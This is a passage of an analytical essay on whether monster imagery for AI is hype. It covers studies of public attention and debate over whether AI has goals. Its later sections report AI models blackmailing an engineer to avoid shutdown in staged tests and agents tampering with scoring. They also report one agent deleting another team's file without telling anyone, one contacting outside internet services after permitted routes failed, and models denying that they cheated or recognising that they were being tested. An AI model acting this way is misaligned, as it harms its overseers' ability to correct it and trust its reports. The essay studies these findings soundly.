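An experiment to test monster comparisons directly would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same one-page factual account of a real AI model and randomly divide the readers into six groups. One group would read only the account. Three groups would also read a short comparison of the model to a monster, with one group each for a golem, a demon and a masked shoggoth. The fifth group would read the account and a warning of the same danger without a monster, and the sixth would read the account and an ordinary boast from a sales brochure.

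Everyone would then guess how many of twenty tasks the model could complete. Some tasks would be useful, such as preparing a tax return, and others harmful, such as breaking into a test network. Finally, each person would divide ten dollars between a fund of AI companies and a fund that follows the whole stock market, and later receive what the investment was worth.

Bingaman and colleagues found a gap of 0.17 standard deviations between their hopeful and frightening statements. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or 3,240 in all.

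If monster imagery works as advertising for AI, people who read a warning that compares AI to a demon should expect AI to do better at useful tasks, and should invest more in AI companies, than people who read the same warning without the comparison. If both groups respond alike, the comparison has no advertising effect beyond that of the warning itself. Comparing AI to a golem, a brainless servant, might even lower people's expectations.

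The researchers would know what the model can do, so they could also check whether an image made people's beliefs less accurate. Suppose people who read only the account guess that the model can complete eight tasks, people who also read about the demon guess twelve, and the true number is fifteen. The demon image would then have made people's guesses more accurate.

### Whether doom crowds out other worries

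Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the claim about distraction. They ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read either nothing or five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The items were real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

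People then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read about threats to humanity and people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

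| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
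| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about doom distracted people from AI's present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was for seriousness in May, when people who had read about doom rated present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just missing statistical significance. In the larger June study, the difference went slightly the other way. The February results suggest that reading about extinction may make people more alert to AI's other harms, but this effect was weaker in June.

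The paper's title says that these stories "do not distract", which is a little stronger than the results support. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that talk about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. Participants answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. The ratings also let people score every danger as equally serious, whereas a newspaper has to choose which ones to put on its front page.

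People who campaign about AI also doubt how well talk of extinction holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of advocacy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, so the prospect of extinction does not seem to draw much public worry away from other harms.

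### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Critics who complain of distraction usually have more in mind than newspaper readers. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set out the argument formally:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that companies should regulate themselves;
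   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examine the premises. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

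They found no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, but they cite no study that looked for the effect and found none, so the claim could still be true.

They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates about AI, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries while playing down the risks. Executives' wealth and power explain their prominence better than talk of extinction does. Academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

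Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google faced a present-day embarrassment in early 2024, when it took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. The OpenAI example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could welcome vague talk about the distant future and still want to silence an employee with a specific complaint.

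The evidence about politicians is better. In 2024, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic harm. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

As for the second premise, attention to one danger of AI may spread to others. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics in Google searches, and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They concede there may be trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction, so someone worried mainly about extinction might not fund it.

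Their version of the argument is easier to defeat than the critics' actual complaint. Its first premise is that all four effects occur, so it is false if any one is missing. A critic who thinks only that talk of extinction takes up legislators' time needs just the last effect, and that complaint is unaffected if the claim about investment is wrong.

### Agendas and budgets

Critics can also answer that surveys of individuals miss distraction within institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, accepts that the work of Hoes and Gilardi counts against the simple claim that individuals forget about present harms, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI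 can make documented harms less visible.

The distinction is fair. Every member of a parliamentary committee may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever, but if the committee spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence, it will not hear from anyone the software rejected. Kayser-Bril makes this kind of claim about how the European Commission changed its priorities, and no survey of the public could confirm or refute it.

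Official records could show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. The laws that Swoboda and colleagues mention are a start, but a critic could pick other examples. A researcher could instead count the hours that one legislature spent each year since 2022 on existential risk, on AI's present harms and on everything else. If the time for present harms shrank as the time for extinction grew, the critics would have good evidence, particularly if it shrank most in the committees that heard the most about extinction. If both grew, AI as a whole was probably taking time from other subjects. A researcher could also compare the grants that large foundations make for each problem, since a dollar spent on one is not available for another.

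## Whether AI systems have anything like a monster's will

Calling a program a demon implies that it has plans of its own, as well as that it can do a lot. People don't attribute intentions to a calculator just because it finds square roots faster than any person does. Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into a hospital's computer network. The hospital then has to worry about who might use the model. If the model were a demon, the hospital would also have to worry about what it might do when nobody was using it.

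Many frightening stories about AI depend on such plans. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, quotes one in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It comes from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", gives people cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It does this because it finds people "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels, not because it hates them. Still, it has a purpose of its own, which it hides while it seems helpful. Critics doubt that a language model could have such a purpose.

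### Goals that observers ascribe

Richard Seymour, who regards the warnings as a sales pitch, gives the fullest version of this doubt in Jacobin. His argument has five steps:

1. People can describe a machine as having a goal whenever this helps them predict what it will do. Philosophers call this taking the "intentional stance". Someone might say, for example, that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees.
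2. A goal of this kind is a regular pattern in the machine's output, which results from the way engineers built it. It is not an inner cause of anything.
3. A language model has only goals of this kind. It is a fixed function that runs each time someone uses it, with no inner life and no active existence over time. Any purposes it reflects belong to people.
4. The frightening story needs more than this. It begins with a goal that training produced by accident, such as staying switched on. That goal then generates others, such as hiding its intentions, resisting changes to its aims and gathering resources.
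5. The story therefore treats a pattern that observers ascribe as though it were a cause inside the machine. Seymour says that criti-hype exploits this slip.

An AI agent's plan can last even though, as Seymour rightly says, the numbers inside a model stay the same while people use it. An agent is a model that a program runs again and again, each time giving it a record of what it has done so far. A plan that the model writes in the first minute can therefore guide what it does hours later.

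The contrast between patterns and causes is harder to defend. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because its setting determines when the boiler comes on. The setting is a cause in the ordinary sense, although the thermostat feels nothing. If a machine regularly reaches the same result from different starting points, some mechanism inside it must explain that, whether or not anyone calls that mechanism a goal.

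Seymour's other example is the loss function, which measures how far a model's prediction is from the correct answer. He says it is convenient to describe reducing this gap as the model's goal. But engineers use the measure to adjust the model during training, and the finished model need not have that goal. Nick Bostrom worries that training might leave a model pursuing a different one.

The argument is strongest where Seymour says that ascribing goals predicts well "in a range of tested circumstances". A pattern that holds in a thousand tests may fail outside them, and predicting that a model will scheme to take over the world means extrapolating far beyond those tests. The same caution applies to good behaviour, since a model that is polite in every test might not stay polite elsewhere.

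### What 81 papers assumed

Researchers who write about existential risk have not always distinguished what an AI system can do from whether it has an inner life. For their review, Bareis and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, human extinction or similar terms. After removing duplicates, they had 188 papers, which they narrowed to 110 by reading the abstracts and then to 81 by reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared list of questions.

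They concluded that humanlike and speculative conceptions of AI prevail in this literature. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Authors often assumed that a machine would become conscious as its performance improved, without explaining how. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political support that AI depends on, and most of the papers presented AI as an agent that develops by itself.

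Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, so it is hard to tell how common these conceptions are. They also criticise some definitions that don't require an inner life. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests that a dangerous system would have to be better than people at some strategically important tasks, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues object that definitions like this take their categories from engineering. Those categories may be a weakness in a theory of intelligence, but they are useful in a theory of danger because researchers can test whether a model can hack, but not whether it is aware of its own mortality. The review weakens arguments based on machine consciousness much more than those based on what machines do.

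### A chess program and its queen

Many people who fear AI agree that it could be dangerous without an inner life. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this point in an earlier cover story for Jacobin, the magazine that published Seymour. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* explains that such people mostly fear that an AI will treat humanity as an obstacle to whatever goals it has, not that it will wake up and turn evil.

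A simple chess program shows how a machine can pursue an outcome without wanting it. Suppose the program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. On each turn it lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to the end of the game. It chooses the move that leads to the best result if the opponent plays perfectly. (Real programs can't look that far ahead from most positions and have to estimate, but a position with few pieces left will do for an example.)

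In one such position, the program can take a pawn, but its opponent will then capture its queen and win, so the move is worth −1. Moving the queen to safety leads to a draw and is worth 0, so the program does that. A spectator says that it wanted to save its queen, although the program contains no code for saving queens. It moved the queen because that avoided a loss. In another game, giving up the queen forces checkmate in two moves, and the program gives it up at once. Saying that the program pursues checkmate predicts its choices in both games, while saying that it wants to keep its queen predicts only the first.

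This answers part of Seymour's fourth step. He thinks a machine could acquire further goals only through "some obscure process". In the chess program, the process is a search through possible moves, which can produce a new intermediate aim on every turn. Some of these aims, such as keeping one's strongest piece, help in most games. People who worry about AI expect money, computing power and staying switched on to be similarly useful for most purposes.

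It would not help the program's opponent to point out that it doesn't really want to win.

The example also shows what else a machine would need to be dangerous. Unplugging the computer would stop the program from winning, but the program does not try to prevent this because it searches only through chess moves. To resist, it would need information about the world outside the game and some way of acting there, and it would have to keep pursuing the same outcome after somebody got in its way.

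In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, Linch expects many future systems to meet these conditions. Linch thinks people mistakenly picture a cleverer chatbot, when some systems will plan, pursue goals and control robots. This is a forecast, but language models already fit part of it. Their training text contains a great deal about people shutting machines down, and agents can run programs and send messages. It is less clear how reliably they pursue one outcome across different situations.

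A machine might also stay switched on without resisting, because its owners would resist shutting it down. Lovely argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier than unplugging it.

### How much anyone understands

The original shoggoth drawing implies less about AI than a picture of a demon would. The best case for it is that nobody understands what training has produced and that the friendly manner is a thin layer on top. Lovecraft's creature suits this case better than many people who share the picture may realise. As *the llm shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* points out, shoggoths had no voice of their own and spoke only in "the imitated accents of their bygone masters". A language model also learned to speak by imitating the people who wrote its training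 text.

Training produces the rules that a language model follows, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can read them afterwards.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, makes the unusually optimistic claim that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, including one that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack ideas together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these neurons to flaws in early network designs and weak tools for studying them. After ordinary improvements to the design of one image model, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

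Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the headline of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* shows that others dispute it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether the methods apply to the leading companies' private models. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to may not be enough to predict what the whole model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

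Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who watch for misbehaviour by reading that reasoning will therefore miss more. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but it now spends more time finding out why particular models misbehaved, including some that tried to cover up what they had done. The claim that "nobody understands it" is now an exaggeration, though no one understands these models well enough to predict reliably what they will do next.

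### How thin the mask is

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's own Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why and how to prevent it in *Teaching Claude Why*.

They concluded that the safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act for itself. They think that in this unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story by behaving as its pre-training text suggested an AI would. The effect of changing the AI's name supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, though it still misbehaved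 fairly often when it was. This is close to what the drawing shows, since some of the good behavior depended on the name.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned its idea of how AIs behave from science fiction. If they are right, stories about monstrous machines have influenced how real machines behave, an effect that the advertising charge leaves out. The researchers trained a model on new stories in which AIs behave well, and it misbehaved less. In a larger experiment, training on such stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the original problem.

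Researchers compared several kinds of training by how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
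| Conversations in which the AI advises people on ethical dilemmas | Close to zero |

Training on the advice conversations worked with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. The user faces the dilemma in these conversations and the model only discusses it, so they are very unlike the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test, by contrast, improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A company can therefore make a mask that either holds or slips in situations outside its training, and the test score alone may not show which.

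Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in an update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found the same problem with the most obvious method. But Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on older models, and Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had trained several newer ones. Lindsey would have had little reason to write this if the better methods had solved the problem.

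Low scores can also mislead because a model may recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on studying the insides of models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour in Anthropic's evaluations and had detected when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues used models that finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it, but they could still have guessed that the situation was staged.

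Jack Lindsey told his father on a podcast that companies train a model to play a character, and that it can slip out of that character into others, some of them rogue (Brink Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*). The drawing instead encourages people to imagine one true creature behind the mask. The name experiment fits Lindsey's account. When "Claude" was missing, the model seems to have fallen back on the many AIs described in its training data, and nothing in the experiment suggests a single hidden personality came out.

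### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Models also misbehave when nobody has written them a dramatic story. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

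| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models and cheated least, though one might expect the strongest to cheat most if models developed a will of their own simply by becoming more powerful. Cheating rates among Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. These results suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains a particular model. But a strong model can also do more of the tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, and it may be better at noticing when it is being tested.

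The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) places those problems "in settings where the stakes are higher". An August study by Anthropic, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), provides some evidence for this, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour in one setting often failed to carry over to another, so bad behaviour may not always carry over either.

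In July the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on computer security tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists the full rates, which ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute had set up one task wrongly, so no model could complete it. One model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off an alarm but did no damage. It is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the deleted file, which could have been carelessness, because the model went on to try routes that weren't permitted after the permitted ones had failed.

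Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute that tested them said the cheating did not show a humanlike intention to deceive. That caution is reasonable, because a false denial may be part of a plan to avoid detection, or it may simply be what an assistant usually says when asked whether it followed the rules.

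### Indifference without malice

Of the five claims a monster image can convey, these findings best support the claim that nobody fully understands AI's nature. They support the claim that AI has a will of its own only in the sense that the chess program has one. Agents have sometimes pursued outcomes that nobody wanted, and at least one kept going when it was blocked, but they did so within tasks that people had given them. None of these tests found a model that kept the same purpose of its own from task to task, as the AI in "AI 2027" does.

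The evidence on escape from control is mixed. Training can nearly eliminate a kind of misbehaviour on a test, but developers can't be sure that the improvement will carry over to a new setting or that they will notice if it doesn't. The cheating rates are weak evidence of great power, since an agent may cheat because it can't do the work.

There is also some evidence of indifference. The agent that deleted another team's file treated the file as an obstacle, and may have had no ill will toward the team. This is a very small version of what Lovely says people fear.

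None of these findings shows malice. A malicious agent would harm people even when doing so didn't help its task, or would accept a worse result to hurt someone. Someone who calls AI a demon needs evidence of such behavior, and so far the case for malice rests on the stories. In Anthropic's dilemmas the harm always served a goal, so those tests could not have distinguished a model that wished people harm from one that was merely ruthless.

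Role-play complicates this. A model that starts playing a villain while it has access to a company's email could do much of what a malicious person would do and cause the same losses.

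## What happened when claims of dangerous capability were tested

Testing whether a model can write propaganda or break into a computer network is much easier than testing whether it wishes people harm, which nobody yet knows how to do. Several times since 2019, an AI company has called a model dangerous, critics have accused the company of hype, and outsiders have then checked at least part of the claim.

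### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of readable prose. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to spread fake news, spam and disinformation, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work.

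OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months but warned that it might change this plan if people used the second-largest version maliciously. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that this method had started a debate and that some researchers still recommended it.

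OpenAI worried that GPT-2's prose could fool people and that people would use it to do so. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported on both concerns. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. So GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI had feared, but OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

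OpenAI's finding about misuse of GPT-2 is weaker than it sounds, because it could only have covered the smaller versions. The full model came out the same day, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. But the second-largest version was nearly as convincing, and other groups had released even larger models since August, so people who wanted to spread machine-written lies online in bulk already had the means. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently, which suggests that propagandists did not yet find GPT-2 worth using.

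GPT-2 is a good example for people who think AI companies exaggerate danger. OpenAI was roughly right about what the model could do, but the misuse OpenAI predicted had not appeared when it released the full version.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in almost all the software its researchers had tried it on. Suspicion was reasonable, because a company risks little by boasting about a model that nobody outside can use. In *Mythos or mirage*, an article for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) told readers to "look past the marketing" to the burdens such a model would bring.

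The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the institute's task was to find out whether the model was a real step forward, not to assess Anthropic's motives. The institute had run the same kinds of computer security tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

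Some of the tests were exercises that required a model to break into a specially built system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also built an imitation company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

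Mythos failed on another network, which imitated an industrial site. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. But one success shows that a model can take over such a network, and a real attacker who failed could often try again.

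The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, because nobody defended the simulated ones and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

Commentators drew different conclusions from this evaluation. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" model was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, said the evaluation supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security weaknesses. Willison maintains open-source software, so he would have to repair any weaknesses such a model found in it. Both writers could be right, because a model can be very good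 at finding weaknesses without being able to defeat a competent security team.

Willison also cites the writer Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos did better the more computing its users paid for, so a company that wants to be safe may have to spend more on looking for its own weaknesses than attackers do. This is frightening, but it also gives companies a strong reason to buy more of Anthropic's product, so the evaluation may have advertised Mythos by being accurate.

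### The attack on HAWK

In July, Anthropic made a claim about Mythos that anyone with the right skills could check. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards and survived two years of expert review. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

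Anthropic said the attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. The work of breaking a key grows exponentially with its size, so halving the size cuts the work by far more than half. Experts had expected breaking the smallest version of HAWK to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack needs about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published its paper, with demonstration code, on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also acknowledged the flaw, although some of the designers worked there. The designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in Anthropic's work, so their withdrawal is better evidence of the flaw than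 praise from Anthropic's admirers.

On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thought the two results were "just very different in quality". Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack would take far too much data and computing to run. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. A reader could therefore accept the HAWK result at once and wait for experts to examine the AES one.

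In the AES work, the model's early attempts also ended in misplaced scepticism, with messages saying it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new.

Anthropic did not present either result as a catastrophe. It said that no software in use would have to change, and that experts often find flaws in candidates during such competitions. In an earlier round, researchers had completely broken a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic also predicted that ciphers already in use might have undiscovered weaknesses, and asked how researchers should respond if a model found one.

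### Cryptography in use

In late November 2026, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, an encryption method that banks and hospitals rely on. Parekh reports that people online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. An Anthropic security engineer linked to a website that mentioned a "forthcoming statement", but Anthropic said nothing until it published a paper on the evening of Monday 30 November.

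The paper described a theoretical weakness in two of the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and did not concern RSA. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

The next day, Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, called the actions of Anthropic and OpenAI employees "nefarious". He complained that security staff had lost time investigating vague claims so they could answer worried customers. He was right that the paper put nobody's bank account at risk, though he noted that Anthropic had said so itself. The exaggeration came from the rumours, and the company's silence helped them spread.

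On Wednesday the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on Thursday that this discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Monday's paper. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

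On Saturday OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were the source. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

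Walsh's article covered Monday's paper, and he could not have known about the other discovery. But a reader who concluded from the article on Tuesday that AI had found no flaws in present-day encryption would have been wrong, as the NSA's announcement showed on Wednesday.

The public can't check this claim as it could check the one about HAWK. Whitehouse's agency heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had validated it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed several possible explanations for the government warnings, ranging from a fairly serious discovery that works on ordinary computers to an advance that would matter only once someone builds a large quantum computer. He said that no public information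 made any of them more or less plausible.

The British agency also has an interest, because it wants organisations to adopt the new standards, and Whitehouse said the discovery should stop people treating its deadlines as optional. But the agency doesn't sell AI, and it would look foolish if the details came out and the discovery proved worthless. Rival companies also reported finding such weaknesses separately. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the weaknesses exist, but outsiders know very little about how serious they are.

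The lack of detail encouraged wild interpretations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes fears that large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote an American official who said that people did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

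Tufekci made the hype accusation more carefully than Walsh did. Her essay appeared on the same day as the joint statement, and Parekh summarises it sympathetically. Tufekci says she can't prove that AI companies engineer these panics, but she thinks they profit from them. She was particularly annoyed that Anthropic could have ended the RSA rumour with one post but kept quiet while its share price rose. This is a fair complaint about how the company behaved, even if the secret discovery is real.

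The silence may have had a more innocent reason. If Anthropic already knew about real weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and was discussing with the government what to disclose, it may have been afraid to confirm or deny anything about particular algorithms. The joint statement mentions those discussions but does not give them as the reason. The shares rose on the same Monday that Dario Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the rumour.

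Some cryptographers took a position between panic and dismissal. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) saw no immediate threat from Anthropic's paper but warned against ignoring it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The companies cited her in support of continuing their research. Her argument serves their interests, but cryptographers were strengthening their systems this way long before they had AI to help.

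### How long a task AI can complete

A model that finds a flaw in one signature scheme has succeeded once, perhaps after many failures elsewhere. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure ability more generally. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

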